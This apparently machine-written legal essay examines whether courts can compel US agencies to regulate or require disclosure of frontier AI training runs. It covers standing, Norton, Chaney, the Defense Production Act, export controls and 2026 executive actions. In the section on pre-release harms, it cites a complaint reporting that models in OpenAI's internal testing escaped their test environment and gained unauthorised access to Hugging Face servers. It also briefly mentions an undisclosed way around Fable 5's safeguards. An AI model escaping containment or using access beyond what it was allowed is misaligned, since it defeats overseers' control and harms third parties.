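# Legal duties to regulate or disclose AI training runs: agency inaction and standing to sue

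## Training runs, federal agencies and the law of official inaction

Lawyers use the term "agency inaction" for a government body's refusal to act, failure to act or delay in acting. American courts have heard disputes about it for decades, many of them over pollution, workplace safety and medicines. In these cases, someone believes the law requires an agency to regulate, the agency has not done so, and a judge must decide whether to order it to act. The same body of law would govern a lawsuit asking a court to make a federal agency regulate training runs, the computations that produce the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or explain why it does not, or disclose what it knows about them. The outcome would depend mostly on what Congress has told agencies to do, and only a little on what training runs are.

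### What a training run is, and why laws count operations

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. The model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. Computers feed it text with the next word hidden, compare its prediction with the real word, and adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on worked examples and scored tasks until it can answer questions, write code or operate other software.

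All of this is arithmetic, and the total number of arithmetic operations is the usual measure of a run's size. For the common kind of language model a rule of thumb gives the total for the first and usually largest stage:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, training takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a guess, and about four more operations per parameter to work out the correction, or about six in total. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A run of 10^26 operations would take 100,000 chips about 29 days if each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second.

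A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a legal duty applies to a training run or a model. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 for its heavier duties on general-purpose models. The American figure of 10^26 comes from the reporting order that President Biden signed in 2023. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists that order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

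Lawmakers like to use the number of operations in a training run mainly because a developer can calculate it before the run starts, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. By then the developer has to have settled the model's size, the amount of data and the supply of chips. The count also tracks cost, so a threshold leaves out small firms and most university laboratories. But the count is only a proxy for danger. Training methods improve, so the same ability takes fewer operations each year, and a threshold that Congress or an agency fixed in one year may cover the wrong runs a few years later.

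The meaning of "frontier model" also changes over time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, defines frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, and acknowledges that this is a moving benchmark. Each statute has its own definition.

Before a training run starts, a regulator might want to know who is planning it, how large it will be, where the chips are and how the developer will protect the finished parameters from theft. A stricter regulator might also want the power to refuse permission. Developers save intermediate copies of the model during the run, and a regulator could ask them to test those copies for dangerous skills, report accidents and stop the run if a test goes badly. After the run, it might want test results and a say in whether the model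 is released.

Most public debate is about the release of AI models, but models can cause harm before then, and a rule that applies only at release would not prevent it. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a non-profit organisation filed in a federal court in Washington, models in internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment in July 2026 and gained unauthorised access to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

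### Where an agency's powers come from

A federal agency, such as the Commerce Department or the Environmental Protection Agency, has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute, and anything it does to people outside government must have a basis in the statute's text. An agency that wanted to license training runs would need a law that allows it to. The President can use executive orders to tell agencies how to use the powers Congress gave them, and which to use first, but he cannot give them new regulatory powers over private companies.

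"The Secretary shall issue standards by 1 July" creates a mandatory duty, which is a specific act that the law requires of an agency. Replacing "shall" with "may" makes issuing the standards optional, so there is little ground for complaint if the agency never issues them.

Agencies usually turn such a job into obligations by making a rule. A rule (or regulation) is a general statement about future conduct, and the kind relevant here binds everyone it describes, much as a statute would. For example, a requirement that every developer planning a training run above 10^26 operations notify the department 30 days beforehand would be a rule, if an agency had the power to make it. A letter ordering one named company to do something would not be a rule, because it isn't general.

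The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how federal agencies make rules. For most rules, an agency must publish a proposal, take public comments and explain its final choice. Anyone with an interest may also file a petition for rulemaking, which asks the agency to issue, change or repeal a rule, and the agency must answer it. A court may set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and may compel action that the agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The APA defines agency action to include a failure to act, and without that wording suits over inaction would be much harder to bring.

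The APA supplies a procedure but does not require anyone to regulate AI or anything else, so a claimant has to find that duty in another law. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the Act covers agencies but not the President, so someone who objects to an executive order usually has to wait for an agency to carry it out and then sue the agency.

### Who may bring a case

Even a claimant with a good legal argument needs standing, which is the right to bring the case. The Constitution limits federal courts to actual "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court has derived a three-part test for standing from that limit.

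- **Injury in fact** means harm that is concrete, personal, and actual or imminent: the owner of the fence has it, and a passer-by who merely disapproves of the driving does not.
- **Causation** means that the harm traces back to the conduct in dispute: the lorry flattened the fence, and last week's storm did not.
- **Redressability** means that the order the claimant wants would probably reduce or repair the harm: money from the driver will rebuild the fence, and sending him on a driving course will not.

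The harms that people fear from AI training would mostly occur in the future, affect nearly everyone at once, and come from a company rather than the agency being sued. Each of these features makes a different part of the test for standing harder to meet. Requests for government records are the exception. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), any person may request them, and an agency's refusal is itself enough of an injury to sue on.

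### What the federal government had done by late 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers. In the classified process, the Director of the National Security Agency decides when a model becomes a "covered frontier model", based on its level of ability rather than a count of operations. Under the voluntary framework, developers could ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and help to choose those partners.

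Section 3(c) matters more to a litigant than any of this. It bars reading the framework as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and expressly covers their development as well as their release. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. However, the May draft already contained the disclaimer.

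Then there is section 5(c), under which the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. The order is full of "shall" and deadlines, so it can look like a source of mandatory duties. Those duties run to the President alone. Had the agencies missed their 60 days, no outsider could have sued on the strength of the order. (They apparently did not miss them: on 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete, though the administration did not publish it.)

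Ten days after the signing, on the evening of 12 June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the government had ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for something specific. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes such letters as fairly routine for chip sales to China but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off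 for everybody.

Anthropic believed Commerce issued the order because the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company called the method narrow and said that other public models could find the same software flaws. This account comes from the party with the most to gain from disputing the order, and the government had published neither the letter nor its reasons when Just Security wrote.

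Commerce withdrew the licence requirement in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to a law firm's briefing, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June it wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either Mythos 5 or Fable 5, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority.

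The episode is a poor precedent for anyone who wants training runs regulated. The letter governed who could use existing models. It affected development only indirectly, through the ban on Anthropic's foreign staff, and did not stop the company from training a larger successor. The customer's lawsuit also challenged something an agency had done rather than a failure to act.

The Center for American Progress argues that the government now runs a de facto licensing system. Its best evidence is that on 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, and said it was doing so at the government's request. By 8 July the administration had reportedly cleared a broad launch. The think tank also finds a "stark contradiction" between the directive and section 3(c), but that claim goes too far. Section 3(c) limits only what the framework authorises, while section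 5 of the same order preserves agencies' statutory powers, and Commerce claimed to be using one of them. The think tank's practical point about licensing is stronger than its legal one. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an AI policy newsletter by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), also treats prior approval as the administration's current approach. But an approval system run through phone calls and private letters is of little use to a claimant, who needs a published duty that an agency has failed to perform.

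On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Unlike the June directive, it covers training. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company promises internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment". It also promises an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The signatories added that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. For now the accord is not law, and it names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

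In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that told AI laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December its members met the companies and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives these as 31 December 2026 for external auditors and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. The accord treats a missed deadline only as a broken promise to the White House.

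The November 2026 elections may change this, though they had not by early December. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They take over in January 2027 and will inherit little progress on AI legislation from the old Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

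Three more ambitious proposals would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The revised FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to regulating training runs themselves. According to Hashim and colleagues, the department's AI testing centre could make developers limit how fast capabilities grow or limit the inputs to development, which would presumably include computing power. But the draft seems to use "may" rather than "shall" for this power, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

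A bill may still not pass. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have, and that Trump can veto any that pass. Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"* reports that he told a summit of Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposes any form of strict AI regulation.

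Commerce did issue one binding measure after the elections. Lau and colleagues report that this interim rule, dated 16 November, addresses Chinese developers who rent computing power on restricted chips through data centres abroad. The federal government is therefore willing to restrict access to training hardware out of concern about China, but it has no comparable rule for American companies' training runs.

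### The questions a claimant must answer

Suppose a resident of Ohio thinks a planned training run is unsafe and wants the Commerce Department to require tests before it starts. If the resident sued, the court would consider four questions, and an answer against the resident on any of them could end the case.

1. Which law requires the department to act? Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the accord will do, for the reasons above, and a statute that merely permits action probably won't either.
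2. Has the department refused or delayed? Silence is hard to challenge if nobody has asked for anything, which is why many such disputes begin with a petition for rulemaking.
3. Who may sue? The resident must show a harm of her own that traces back to the missing rule, or find a claimant who can, perhaps an organisation or a state.
4. What can the court order? Judges will tell an agency to answer a petition, to give better reasons or to meet a deadline. They very rarely tell it what its rule must contain.

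The fourth answer affects the third. If the most the resident can win is a reasoned letter from the department, she has to persuade the judge that the letter would make her safer, or find a statute that gives her a right to the letter itself.

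## Finding a law that requires the government to act

The Ohio resident must first find a law that requires the Commerce Department to set tests for training runs. The word "shall" in a law is a good start, but a court may still have nothing to enforce. The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), arose from off-road driving in the Utah desert.

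Federal law required the Bureau of Land Management, part of the Interior Department, to manage certain roadless areas "so as not to impair" their suitability for preservation as wilderness. Environmental groups argued that the bureau was breaking this law by letting people damage the land with motorcycles and all-terrain vehicles. They sued under the APA provision on action "unlawfully withheld", and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them.

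Justice Scalia's opinion set a two-part test. A court can compel only a discrete action, and only one that the law requires.

The first part comes from the APA's definition of agency action, which lists rules, orders, licences, sanctions, relief and "failure to act". The first five are particular things an agency either issues or doesn't. Scalia read "failure to act" as limited to particular actions too, so a claimant can complain that an agency failed to issue a rule but not that it is managing land badly. The second part comes from mandamus, an old court order that judges used to make officials perform acts the law gave them no choice about. This part also applies to complaints about delay, because a delay can't be unreasonable if the law never required the action.

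The duty to keep the land fit for wilderness failed this test. It was "mandatory as to the object to be achieved", Scalia wrote, but it left the bureau to decide how to achieve it. The groups suggested that a judge could order the bureau to comply and leave the method open. Scalia answered that the judge would then have to decide whether the bureau had complied, and would end up running it. As an example of a duty that judges should not supervise, he cited a law requiring officials to manage a park in New Orleans so as to preserve knowledge of the history of jazz.

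As a contrast, he cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to establish certain regulations. A court could have ordered the commission to issue them promptly but could not have dictated their content.

The groups also relied on a statement in the bureau's plan that one area "will be monitored and closed if warranted". The Court read this as what the bureau hoped to do if it had the money and no more urgent work. A plan with clear binding language might be enforceable, and a regulation with the force of law would be. Much of what the federal government has published on AI consists of plans and frameworks, and after *Norton* a statement in one of them that an agency "will" do something gives a claimant little basis for forcing the agency to do it.

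### Reading a statute for a duty

Suppose Congress passed a one-line law on training runs. Small changes of wording would decide what a court could do with it.

| Wording | What a court could order |
|---|---|
| The Secretary "shall issue testing standards by 1 July 2027" | After that date, standards, with the content left to the Secretary |
| "shall issue testing standards" | The same, but only once the delay has become unreasonable |
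| "shall issue testing standards for training runs that in his judgment endanger the public" | No standards until he makes that judgment; perhaps a lawful reason for not making it |
| "shall ensure that training runs are safe" | Probably nothing, because this is an object and not a discrete act |
| "may issue testing standards" | No standards; at most an answer to a petition |

Under the third wording, a finding triggers a duty to use a power that is otherwise optional. The Clean Air Act's provision on vehicle emissions works this way, which is why people who want a duty to regulate AI so often cite it. None of the statutes that might apply to frontier training has a comparable trigger for AI risk.

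### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for the Korean War. It lets the President direct private industry for national defence, and presidents have interpreted "defence" broadly. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported that President Trump turned to it in October 2026 to raise petrol and diesel output. President Biden's 2023 reporting order relied on the Act's information-gathering section.

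Under that section the President "shall be entitled" to obtain information, demand reports and inspect records, as he thinks necessary for administering the Act. Despite the word "shall", this gives the President a power without requiring him to use it. The Act's general rulemaking section helps a claimant even less, because under the text in the U.S. Code the President "may" issue such regulations as he "may determine to be appropriate". The Act also lets him prioritize some contracts and allocate scarce materials, powers that could in theory cover AI chips, but it doesn't require him to do either.

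The Act has its own exemption from the APA, but the APA's provisions on judicial review probably still apply. The exemption, in the U.S. Code's title on *War and National Defense*, exempts "any regulation issued under this chapter" from sections 551 to 559, which contain the APA's rules of procedure. It does not mention sections 701 to 706, the separate chapter on judicial review. Until 1992 the exemption was much broader and took all "functions" under the Act out of nearly the whole APA. Congress seems to have narrowed it on purpose, and at the same time added a substitute procedure that requires 30 days for public comment, with written responses, unless urgent circumstances justify a temporary rule.

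Sections 551 to 559 include the right to petition for a rule and the agency's duty to give brief reasons for a denial. Government lawyers could argue that the exemption removes both. The claimant would reply that it covers only regulations that an agency has "issued", and no agency has issued the one she wants. I think most lawyers would agree that her reading fits the text better, but it would entitle her only to an answer. She would also need to sue an agency to which the President has delegated the power, not the President himself.

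The Act is also temporary. Congress had extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Service lists only four sections as exempt from the expiry clause, and the information-gathering section is not one of them. A stopgap law in September extended expiring programmes, including defence production, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). That law ends on 11 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

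### The Export Control Reform Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad, or to foreign nationals inside the United States. Of the five laws, it comes closest to imposing a real duty. Officials must run a continuing process to identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and Commerce "shall" then establish appropriate controls on exporting them. But the Act sets no deadline, and it lets officials decide which technologies to identify and Commerce decide which controls are appropriate.

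Even if the Act imposed a clearer duty, its exclusion from the APA would make that duty hard to enforce. Unlike the Defense Production Act, it expressly excludes sections 701 to 706, so plaintiffs cannot use the APA to claim that an agency has withheld action or that its reasons are arbitrary. It also removes the right to petition. Plaintiffs could still bring a constitutional claim or argue that officials acted wholly outside their powers, but neither helps much against an agency that has done nothing. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court confined the argument about officials' powers to extreme cases, such as action that a statute specifically prohibits. Mandamus is available in principle, but it requires a definite command, which the Act lacks.

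The June 2026 letter to Anthropic tested how far the Act reaches. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce based the letter on the Act's provision on emerging technologies and on a regulation covering items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The firm has doubts about both what Commerce chose to control and how it did so.

The letter applied to the model itself, whereas earlier policy had sought to control a model's weights (the parameters that training produces), as in a January 2025 rule that the Trump administration chose not to enforce. Under the Act, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item. A model that can write working attack code might well qualify as technology if Commerce named what the code was for.

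The method was a ban on remote access. A customer who sends a question to a model and receives an answer never gets a copy of the model. Commerce had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive its code or underlying technology. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give the department power over such use, and Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Congress thinks the power is missing. The bill is some evidence of that, but not strong evidence, because legislators also propose bills to settle doubts about whether a power already exists. The firm's stronger argument is that a worldwide licence requirement for every foreign person has no precedent under a regulation aimed at particular countries.

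Export controls are harder to apply to a training run than to a release, because American engineers who train a model on chips in Texas export nothing. The Commerce Department could restrict the foreign engineers on the team or the chips in a data centre abroad. Either restriction might slow a training run, but neither would let the department require safety tests.

The department also shows little interest in turning its powers into rules. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter before it went out, and said that such letters do not need their review. Members also asked him why the bureau had not acted on an October 2025 letter in which four committee chairmen named high-risk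 sectors for it to address. The chairmen could question him about their letter at a hearing but could not have sued to enforce it, because it was not a law.

### Consumer protection and product safety

The Federal Trade Commission Act uses the language of duty, but only for a broad goal. Congress "empowered and directed" the commission to prevent unfair or deceptive business practices. That goal is much like keeping land fit for wilderness, and the discrete steps towards it are optional. The commission "may" write rules. It "shall" bring a complaint when it has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law, but only if the commissioners also think a case would serve the public interest.

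The FTC still has considerable powers. It can demand special reports from developers, and it can act against one that lies about its safety testing. A company that promised controls "during training" in the September accord and then didn't use them might face a deception case. A case based on danger alone would have to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. That would be difficult for a model still in training, because it has no consumers yet. The APA's provisions on judicial review apply to the FTC, but courts rarely review a decision not to prosecute.

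Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a separate commission may set safety standards for consumer products, which the Act defines as articles made or distributed for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation and so on. It is doubtful that software alone is an "article", and a half-trained model on a company's own servers fits that definition even less well. The strongest "shall" in the Act works against the claimant, because the commission must rely on a voluntary industry standard when it would adequately reduce the risk and most firms are likely to follow it. An AI company would certainly cite the White House accord as such a standard.

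The Act contains one duty that courts can enforce under *Norton*. When someone petitions for a safety rule, the commission must grant or deny the petition within a reasonable time and give its reasons. A petition about AI training would probably fail under the Act's definition of a product, but the petitioner could still insist on a decision with reasons, and APA review is available.

### Emergency economic powers

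The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President block or regulate transactions once he has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The transactions must involve property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The President could use the Act against a foreign company that rents American computing power to train a model, but he could hardly use it against an American company that trains a model at home for American investors.

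The Act grants every important power with the word "may", and the President decides whether to declare an emergency. The Act requires him to consult Congress and report to it, but he owes those duties to Congress. Actions under the Act are not generally excluded from the APA, so courts can review what the Treasury does under it. But courts can't use the APA to review the President's failure to declare an emergency. The APA's rulemaking section, including the right to petition, also does not apply to military or foreign affairs functions.

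In February 2026 the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. Courts would be sceptical of a President who claimed that the same word let him license training runs.

### Why a deadline in an executive order does not help

Executive orders contain the discrete commands and firm dates that these statutes lack, but they normally also include a clause disclaiming any rights against the government. Section 5(c) of the June 2026 order is one example. Another, which the U.S. Code reproduces from an Obama order on defence production, disclaims any right or benefit, "substantive or procedural", against the government or its officers.

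Even without such a clause, the claimant would have trouble, because the APA enforces what the law requires, and a President can usually extend an order's deadline or cancel the order at any time. Courts have sometimes treated an order as law when the President issued it under a specific grant of power from Congress, but the order's legal force then comes from the statute. If an agency carries out an order by issuing a regulation, the regulation binds the agency too until the agency repeals it, and a discrete duty in the regulation can support a suit.

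### A constitutional duty to protect

If no statute requires the government to act, the Constitution might. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. A claimant could argue that a government deprives people of their lives when it knows about a deadly risk and lets it grow.

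The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989). Joshua DeShaney was four when his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. County social workers had received repeated reports of abuse and recorded their suspicions, but they left him in the home. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the due process clause limits what the state may do to people but does not guarantee them protection from one another.

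The Court left an exception for people in custody. When the state locks someone up, it must keep him reasonably safe because it has taken away his ability to look after himself. This exception covers prisoners and committed patients, but not the public at large. The Court also remarked that the state had played no part in creating the danger Joshua faced, which led many lower courts to recognise another exception for dangers the state creates itself. The Supreme Court has never adopted this second exception, and at least one federal appeals court has declined to. Where it exists, claimants usually need to show that officials took some positive step that put particular people in danger, and that they knew of the risk and disregarded it.

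A claimant in an AI case would point to positive steps the government has taken, such as providing federal land and power for data centres, awarding contracts, and permitting chip sales abroad. These steps contribute to AI development, but they don't endanger any particular person, and officials can give ordinary reasons for each.

Mandatory wording in a state law does not by itself create a constitutional right to enforcement. *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) involved a Colorado statute that said police "shall arrest" a person who violates a restraining order. Jessica Gonzales's estranged husband violated such an order by taking their three daughters. The police put her off for hours, and he killed the girls. The Supreme Court held that she had no constitutional right to have the order enforced, partly because police have traditionally had discretion over arrests.

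*Juliana v. United States* was the most ambitious attempt to get around these cases. Twenty-one young people sued the federal government in an Oregon federal court in 2015 for promoting fossil fuels despite knowing they would harm the climate. They asked the court to order the government to produce a plan to cut emissions. In 2016, the trial judge, Ann Aiken, ruled that they had a fundamental right to a climate system capable of sustaining human life, and she allowed their state-created danger claim to proceed.

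In January 2020 the appeals court dismissed the case by two votes to one, without deciding whether she was right, because it found that no court could grant the remedy. Judge Hurwitz wrote that an effective plan would need "a host of complex policy decisions" that belonged to the other branches. Judge Staton replied in dissent that a court could offer real relief without managing every detail or halting climate change by itself. The plaintiffs then narrowed their request to a declaration that the country's fossil-fuel energy system was unconstitutional, which would not have required the court to supervise anything. They lost again in May 2024, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

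A suit over AI training would start from a worse position. The appeals court accepted that some of the *Juliana* plaintiffs had already suffered harm from climate change and that federal policy had contributed to it. Most of the harm that people fear from frontier training has not happened. The government's part is also smaller, since private companies decide what to train. Young plaintiffs did win in Montana in *Held v. Montana*, but the state constitution there promises a "clean and healthful environment" in so many words. The federal Constitution promises nothing similar about the environment, let alone about software. (European human rights law does recognise some duties to protect life, which is a different matter.)

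### When the agency may lack the power to act

The resident argues that the department must act, but the department may respond that it lacks the legal authority to do so. Recent Supreme Court decisions have made that argument easier to make.

The most important of these cases is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which concerned a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. The Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides an issue of vast economic and political significance, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. The justices become suspicious when an agency finds a sweeping new power in an old or minor provision, and more so when Congress has considered granting that power and has not done so. A licensing system for frontier training based on the Defense Production Act of 1950 would raise all of these suspicions. A demand for information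 probably would not, since the Act expressly authorises information-gathering.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the 40-year-old practice of judges accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. This hurts an agency that wants to stretch its powers, but it may help a claimant when the agency argues that its powers are narrow, because judges owe that reading no deference either. The decision still leaves room for discretion that Congress has plainly granted, and the phrase "as the President may determine to be appropriate" grants it very plainly.

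In a later case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court declined to revive an old doctrine that would have stopped Congress from giving agencies broad powers, so Congress can still give an agency broad authority over AI. But on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the President. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) interprets these cases as moving power towards institutions whose decisions the public can understand and trace. He thinks the Court has identified a real problem, but that its remedy will weaken expert government just as advanced AI makes it more necessary.

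*Slaughter* began with the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the few agencies with any claim to jurisdiction over AI training runs. The ruling does not change the commission's legal duties, but it lets the President dismiss the commissioners who decide how to perform them, so a petitioner can expect their view of AI to resemble his.

### Whether existing laws are enough

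Kessler made the government's case for existing law when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. In June, one letter took two leading models offline within hours, which gives him some support. Justice Kavanaugh's separate opinion in *Consumers' Research* also provides a respectable legal argument. He noted that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy, where Congress usually means to give the President discretion. If he is right, export control and defence production laws are a safer basis for government action than an ordinary regulatory statute.

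That argument has since become weaker. In *Learning Resources*, three of the six justices in the majority applied the doctrine to an emergency statute about foreign threats, and the other three reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. Anthropic's compliance with the June letter shows that the letter had practical force, but does not settle whether it was legal.

The legal study *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers a system in which developers would need approval to train a model, release its weights or offer access to it. It concludes that such a system can survive in court, but that the major questions doctrine will require Congress to pass new legislation first. Even then, it warns, ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Mark and Scher favour restrictions on dangerous AI, so their conclusion that new legislation is needed is more persuasive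 than the same conclusion from an industry lawyer.

Mark and Scher have the stronger argument on approval for domestic training runs. Existing law is probably enough to require reporting if an administration wants the information. But neither conclusion establishes a duty that the resident could enforce. The statutes' broad, permissive wording allows the President to act without requiring it, so even a judge who reads them as granting broad power will have to conclude that they leave the choice to him.

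Congress could change this by adding one sentence to the Defense Production Act. A sentence saying that the Commerce Secretary "shall" issue a rule by a fixed date on reporting training runs above a stated size would meet the *Norton* test. Congress could add it while working on the Act, which needs regular renewal. A House committee approved a bill to modernise the Act by 41 votes to none in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

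## Challenging a refusal to regulate, or a delay

People can still ask an agency to regulate when a statute permits regulation but does not require it. Suppose the Ohio resident petitions the Commerce Department for a rule requiring any developer planning a training run above 10^26 operations to report it 30 days before it starts. The report would include the size of the run, the location of the chips and the plans for protecting the finished model. She relies on the information-gathering section of the Defense Production Act, which the department already uses to send compulsory surveys to defence suppliers. The Export Control Reform Act would not help her, because it removes the right to petition. This example assumes that Congress extends the Defense Production Act beyond December and that a judge accepts her reading of the Act's partial exemption from the APA.

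What a court can do for a petitioner depends on the kind of inaction she is challenging. Judges presume that they may not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law against someone. They do review the refusal of a petition for a rule, though they seldom overturn it. If the agency never answers the petition, they will eventually order it to answer, but this usually takes years.

### Decisions not to enforce

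The Supreme Court settled the first point in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case brought by death row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drugs used in lethal injections, but only for medical purposes. The prisoners argued that using them for executions broke federal drug law, and that untrained staff might well botch the injections. They asked the FDA to put warnings on the labels, seize the drugs from the prisons and recommend prosecutions. The commissioner refused. He doubted that he had power over executions, and said he would not intervene even if he did, because the agency normally acted on unapproved uses only where it saw a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud.

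An appeals court sided with the prisoners, and all nine justices voted to reverse it. The APA excludes from review any action "committed to agency discretion by law", which the Court read to cover cases where the statute gives a judge no standard to measure the decision against. Judges usually presume that they may review what an agency does, but Justice Rehnquist wrote that they should presume the opposite when an agency refuses to enforce. He reasoned that an agency deciding whether to bring a case has to weigh its chances of winning, its budget and its other work, and that judges are poorly placed to second-guess that decision. An agency that does nothing also coerces nobody and gives a judge no definite act to examine. Rehnquist compared the decision to a prosecutor's choice not to charge someone.

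Congress can rebut the presumption by telling an agency when to enforce. In 1975, for instance, the Court allowed review under a union-election law under which the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a member's complaint and "shall" sue if he finds probable cause. *Chaney* also left open whether a court could review a refusal that rests only on the agency's belief that it has no jurisdiction, or a general policy of non-enforcement so extreme that the agency has abdicated its responsibilities. Justice Brennan, concurring, added that a court might also review a refusal to enforce a regulation that is still in effect. The presumption is still the law, although Justice Marshall, who agreed that the prisoners should lose, disliked it and hoped that lawyers would come to see it as a relic of one odd case.

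In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, made a request of this kind when it asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of its GPT models. The commission could have ignored the request, and under *Chaney* the group almost certainly could not have challenged that decision in court.

The resident therefore needs to word her petition carefully. The Supreme Court applied its presumption against judicial review to refusals to investigate as well as refusals to enforce. If she asks the Commerce Department to demand details of one company's next training run, she is asking for an investigation, and a judge will probably decline to review the department's refusal. A judge will review the refusal if she instead asks for a rule that covers every run above 10^26 operations.

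Some requests fall between enforcement and rulemaking. In 2014, a federal appeals court ruled for the FDA in one such case, in which environmental groups wanted the agency to start proceedings to withdraw its approval of certain animal drugs. *Administrative Law Recent Case*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls this "miscellaneous agency inaction" and argues that the Supreme Court's decisions leave it uncertain whether courts may review it. A petition asking an agency to declare a specific AI model dangerous would face the same uncertainty.

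### The AI Diffusion Rule

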